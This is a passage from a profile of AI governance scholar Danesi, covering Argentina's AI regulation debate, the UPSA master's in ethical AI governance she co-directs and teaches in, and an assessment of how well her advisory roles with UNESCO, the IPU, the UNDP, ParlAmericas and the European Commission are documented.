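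Argentina's government disagrees with Danesi about regulation. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, opposed state intervention in AI. El Cronista's *En un debate intenso sobre la regulación de la IA* quotes him as saying that the government wants to eliminate regulations, not redesign them. In his view, most Argentine rules exist because interest groups used the state to close off markets and win privileges. Applied to audits, his argument would be that a large company can pay for them more easily than a new competitor can. Danesi fears that a few technology companies already hold too much power, and she sees binding rules as a way to limit it. Restricting compulsory audits to high-risk systems would spare many small firms, but a start-up that sells hiring software would still need one.

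Argentina's Congress has been more open to legislation. *Marcos regulatorios de la IA* (Guilera, Pomares and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43 AI bills then before it. Another bill, *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, 2026), would regulate the responsible use of any AI introduced, distributed, used or sold in the country.

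## What posts and advisory roles does Danesi hold now?

Danesi's main post is at UPSA, where she is a professor and co-directs an online master's degree in the ethical governance of AI. Her biographies also list roles with UNESCO, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), ParlAmericas and the European Commission, but the evidence for these is thinner. ParlAmericas has a record of her speaking at one of its events in 2023. For the others, the biographies give only titles, with no dates, reports or projects.

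### The master's degree

Danesi runs the degree with Jesús Manuel Conderana Cerrillo, a philosopher at UPSA who works on Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas and virtue ethics. UPSA's brochure for the degree, *Gobernanza ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), lists both as co-directors. UPSA's guide to the final project, *Trabajo de fin de máster*, puts Conderana in charge of the master's and calls Danesi co-director. The Eurolatinstudies biography calls Danesi the director and does not mention Conderana. "Co-director" is the safer title because both university documents use it for Danesi.

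Danesi also had a research affiliation with UPSA's Institute for European Studies and Human Rights in 2023-24 and may still have it. The Institute organised the degree that year with the Faculty of Philosophy. The 2023-24 brochure, *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial*, credits an Institute research group called "EU & Ethics Governance of Artificial Intelligence" and lists Danesi as the Institute's contact. The group's name is close to the one that Danesi and Torres Jarrín gave their G20 programme in 2024. The 2026-27 course guides do not mention the Institute.

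The master's is a *título propio*, which a Spanish university awards on its own authority, not an official master's degree. It carries 60 European credits, the workload of one full-time academic year. It has 25 places and costs €4,140. Classes are online and in Spanish, on Tuesdays and Wednesdays from September to June.

Students take fourteen subjects and write a final project. The subjects include the philosophy of technology, human-machine interaction, the governance of AI in the EU and UNESCO, the big technology companies and human rights, and the ethical use of AI in the public and private sectors. One is an introduction to AI, but none has programming or statistics in its title. In 2023-24 UPSA aimed the degree at graduates in philosophy, law, computing, engineering and journalism, among others, so the teachers could not assume much technical knowledge.

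The final project is worth 12 credits, a fifth of the degree. Students write up to 10,000 words and can submit a literature review or a proposal, such as one for a regulation or a strategic plan. The project staff include Tomás Balmaceda, the philosopher who gave the SABF talk with Danesi, and Diego Fernández Slezak, a computer scientist who co-founded a company that applies AI to medical images.

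According to UPSA, graduates could become AI governance advisers, algorithm auditors, ethics team leaders or staff of international regulators. UPSA also promised in its 2023-24 brochure that they would learn to draw up strategic plans, design legislation and write guides to good practice. The G20 brief also includes national plans and guides to good practice, so the degree would train people to carry out parts of Danesi's programme.

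### What Danesi teaches in 2026-27

Danesi is responsible for three of the fourteen subjects, which together make up 10 of the 60 credits:

| Subject | Credits | Dates | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital rights and algorithmic audits | 4 | 15 September 2026 to 31 January 2027 | Individual written assignment |
| Digital violence and generative AI | 3 | 1 February to 30 June 2027 | Individual written assignment |
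| Summer school | 3 | One week between May and July 2027 | Summary of each speaker's main conclusions |

The course on digital rights starts with the effects of AI on branches of law, including civil, criminal, tax and employment law. It then covers bias, neurorights and national AI strategies, and then the agencies that supervise AI and how to design them. The last of its six units covers algorithmic audits and impact assessments, which are studies of how a system may affect people and their rights.

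UPSA says students should be able to audit algorithms by the end. That is ambitious for one unit of a four-credit course, especially since audits involve statistics and the reading list is mainly legal. Students could audit a real system for the written assignment, but the guide does not require it. They probably learn enough to commission an audit, check its method and understand its legal consequences, but a lawyer with no technical training would still need a statistician or engineer to carry it out. This fits Danesi's view that teams from several disciplines should do audits.

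The course on digital violence is newer and was not in the 2023-24 curriculum. It begins with the EU's laws on digital markets and digital services, then covers how platforms use AI to manage content and real cases of deepfakes. Later units cover international conventions on women's rights, elections and the control of algorithms. The unit on censorship and freedom of expression reflects Danesi's background in consumer law by including adhesion contracts. These are standard contracts, such as a social network's terms of use, that a user can accept or refuse but not negotiate.

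UPSA expects students to finish this course able to explain what algorithms do on platforms and in the production of deepfakes, and to produce governance documents for government, companies, civil society or universities. The guide does not specify the kind of document, but a company's policy on sexual deepfakes could be one.

### The summer school

The week-long summer school takes place in Salamanca, though students can also follow it remotely. UPSA's *Summer School*, the course guide, allots three hours each to several kinds of outside speaker, including an expert from the European Commission, a Spanish government official working on AI, and someone from UNESCO, the OECD or the UN. Students are expected to learn who the leading figures in the field are and to be able to compare and criticise different approaches to governing AI, but the assessment only requires them to summarise the speakers'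 conclusions.

The previous edition ran from 29 June to 3 July 2026. Its programme, UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), lists Danesi as moderator on four of the five days and as teacher of a workshop on managing projects with AI. It also lists talks by Eugenio Llamas Pombo, one of her thesis supervisors, on AI's effect on law, and by Iban García del Blanco, a former member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, on European governance.

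The listed speakers also included people from Google, Telefónica and Huawei, so students get to question the companies as well as their critics. Danesi distrusts companies' promises to regulate themselves, but the G20 brief also called for governments to hold permanent talks with them.

### UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched this network of experts in April 2023 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The network helps governments and companies ensure that women are equally represented in the design and use of AI, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a survey by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The International Association of Universities says the network also supports the gender-related parts of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The Recommendation is not binding, and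 the network cannot force governments or companies to act.

UPSA and Eurolatinstudies both list Danesi as a member. UPSA's brochure places her in the network's "MSCG" without explaining the abbreviation. Neither biography says when she joined or credits her with any particular report or training course for the network.

There is some indirect evidence of contact. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO director and co-chair of the network, was on the programme with Danesi for the opening session of the 2026 summer school. Gabriela Ramos was due to speak two days later. She had also co-chaired the network while at UNESCO, according to GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*. The invitations make Danesi's membership more believable, but they relate to her work for UPSA, not for UNESCO.

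### The IPU and the UNDP

The IPU is the global organisation of national parliaments. It was founded in 1889 and has 183 members, according to its *Impact Report 2025*. It passes resolutions, trains parliamentarians and helps them exchange experience, but each parliament decides whether to follow the IPU's advice.

In October 2024 the IPU's members unanimously adopted a resolution on AI, democracy and human rights. *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*, a later IPU conference report, turns the resolution into recommendations, including risk-based rules, firm limits on systems that clearly threaten human rights or public safety, and regular hearings and round tables with experts. Danesi would agree with much of this, but the report does not name her.

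UPSA, the only source for this role, lists Danesi as a member of the Expert Group on Parliaments and Digital Policy but gives no dates. According to ParlAmericas' *Digital governance and AI*, the group lets parliamentarians, their staff, academics and international organisations share good practice and develop guidance. The group has no power over legislation, so a member can influence a law only if a parliament takes up the group's material.

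The UNDP, the UN's development agency, supports governments and parliaments with advice and projects. Like the IPU, it cannot pass laws. UPSA's brochure mentions the UNDP straight after the expert group, in a sentence that can mean either that Danesi belongs to a separate UNDP body or that the group belongs to both the IPU and the UNDP. The second reading, which would give her one role here instead of two, is more likely because ParlAmericas says that the IPU and the UNDP host the group together.

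The group may have grown out of a meeting in Geneva in October 2024, where the IPU and the UNDP consulted experts on how parliaments deal with digital policy. The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association's report *Commonwealth Parliamentarians champion multilateralism and digital governance at 149th IPU Assembly* (2024) lists ParlAmericas and UNESCO among the participants but does not mention Danesi. A consultant who helped run the meeting drafted a proposal for a permanent working group, according to Caribou's *UNDP Parliamentary Digital Policy Capacity Building*. The consultant's firm does not say whether it became the expert group.

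### ParlAmericas

ParlAmericas, based in Ottawa, brings together the 35 national legislatures of the Americas and the Caribbean. It organises meetings, publishes guidance and promotes cooperation between parliaments. Its members can use ideas from this work to introduce bills in their own legislatures, but ParlAmericas cannot legislate.

Danesi spoke at ParlAmericas' online meeting on AI and digital rights on 15 June 2023. The other panellists were Kenneth Pugh, a Chilean senator, and Washington Abdala, Uruguay's ambassador to the Organization of American States. According to ParlAmericas' *Intercambio parlamentario virtual sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales* (2023), more than 90 people from 19 countries took part, mainly legislators, parliamentary staff, academics and representatives of international organisations.

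At the meeting, ParlAmericas presented its Digital Caucus, a group of legislators who would work on proposals for regulating AI. Danesi therefore had an audience that could act on her advice. Participants concluded that regulation need not stifle innovation and should take gender equality into account. These conclusions sound much like Danesi's views, but ParlAmericas attributes them to the whole meeting, so they cannot be credited to her in particular.

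The event's press release (ParlAmericas, 2023) introduces Danesi as a researcher at UPSA's Institute, not as a consultant, though she may have become one later. UPSA calls her a consultant to ParlAmericas, and Eurolatinstudies calls her an adviser, but neither describes the work. The work could have involved the expert group, since ParlAmericas works with that group on AI governance.

### The European Commission

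The Commission has far more power than the other bodies on Danesi's list. It proposes EU laws, including the AI Act and the reform of product liability, and helps enforce them after the European Parliament and member states' governments approve them. Outside consultants have no vote in these decisions, and their influence depends on what the Commission asks for and who reads the advice.

According to UPSA, Danesi advises the Commission on "digital transformation", which could cover anything from putting public services online to regulating AI. Eurolatinstudies calls her an adviser to the Commission without giving a subject. Neither biography names a department or a project, so there is no basis for linking the role to the liability reforms she studied in her thesis.

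Danesi works with people who have closer ties to the Commission. Two of the teachers listed for the master's final project are Enzo Maria Le Fevre, who heads an information management team there, and Gianluca Misuraca, who leads a Commission initiative called InTouchAI.eu. Le Fevre is also a researcher at IALAB, the UBA laboratory where Danesi was a coordinator.

### The Argentine posts

It is less clear which of her Argentine posts Danesi still holds. The CV in UPSA's 2026-27 guide to the digital rights course describes her as a researcher and teacher at UBA, deputy director of its postgraduate programme in AI and law, and a coordinator of IALAB. It also lists her as deputy director of the health law institute of the San Isidro bar association, near Buenos Aires, and director of the Hammurabi journal.

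Much of this CV is probably old. It mentions her doctorate twice, as if someone had added it to an existing text. It also describes the traffic manual as her book but omits *El imperio de los algoritmos*, and its latest date is 2020, the year of her TEDx talk.

In the shorter CV in the final project guide, UPSA says in the present tense that Danesi teaches and does research at UBA, is deputy director of the postgraduate programme and directs the journal. This CV omits IALAB and the San Isidro institute, but it may just be a condensed version of the longer one. The master's brochure lists no Argentine posts, possibly because its biography is only a few lines long. Danesi may well still work at UBA, but these documents all come from her Spanish employer, and UBA would have to confirm it.
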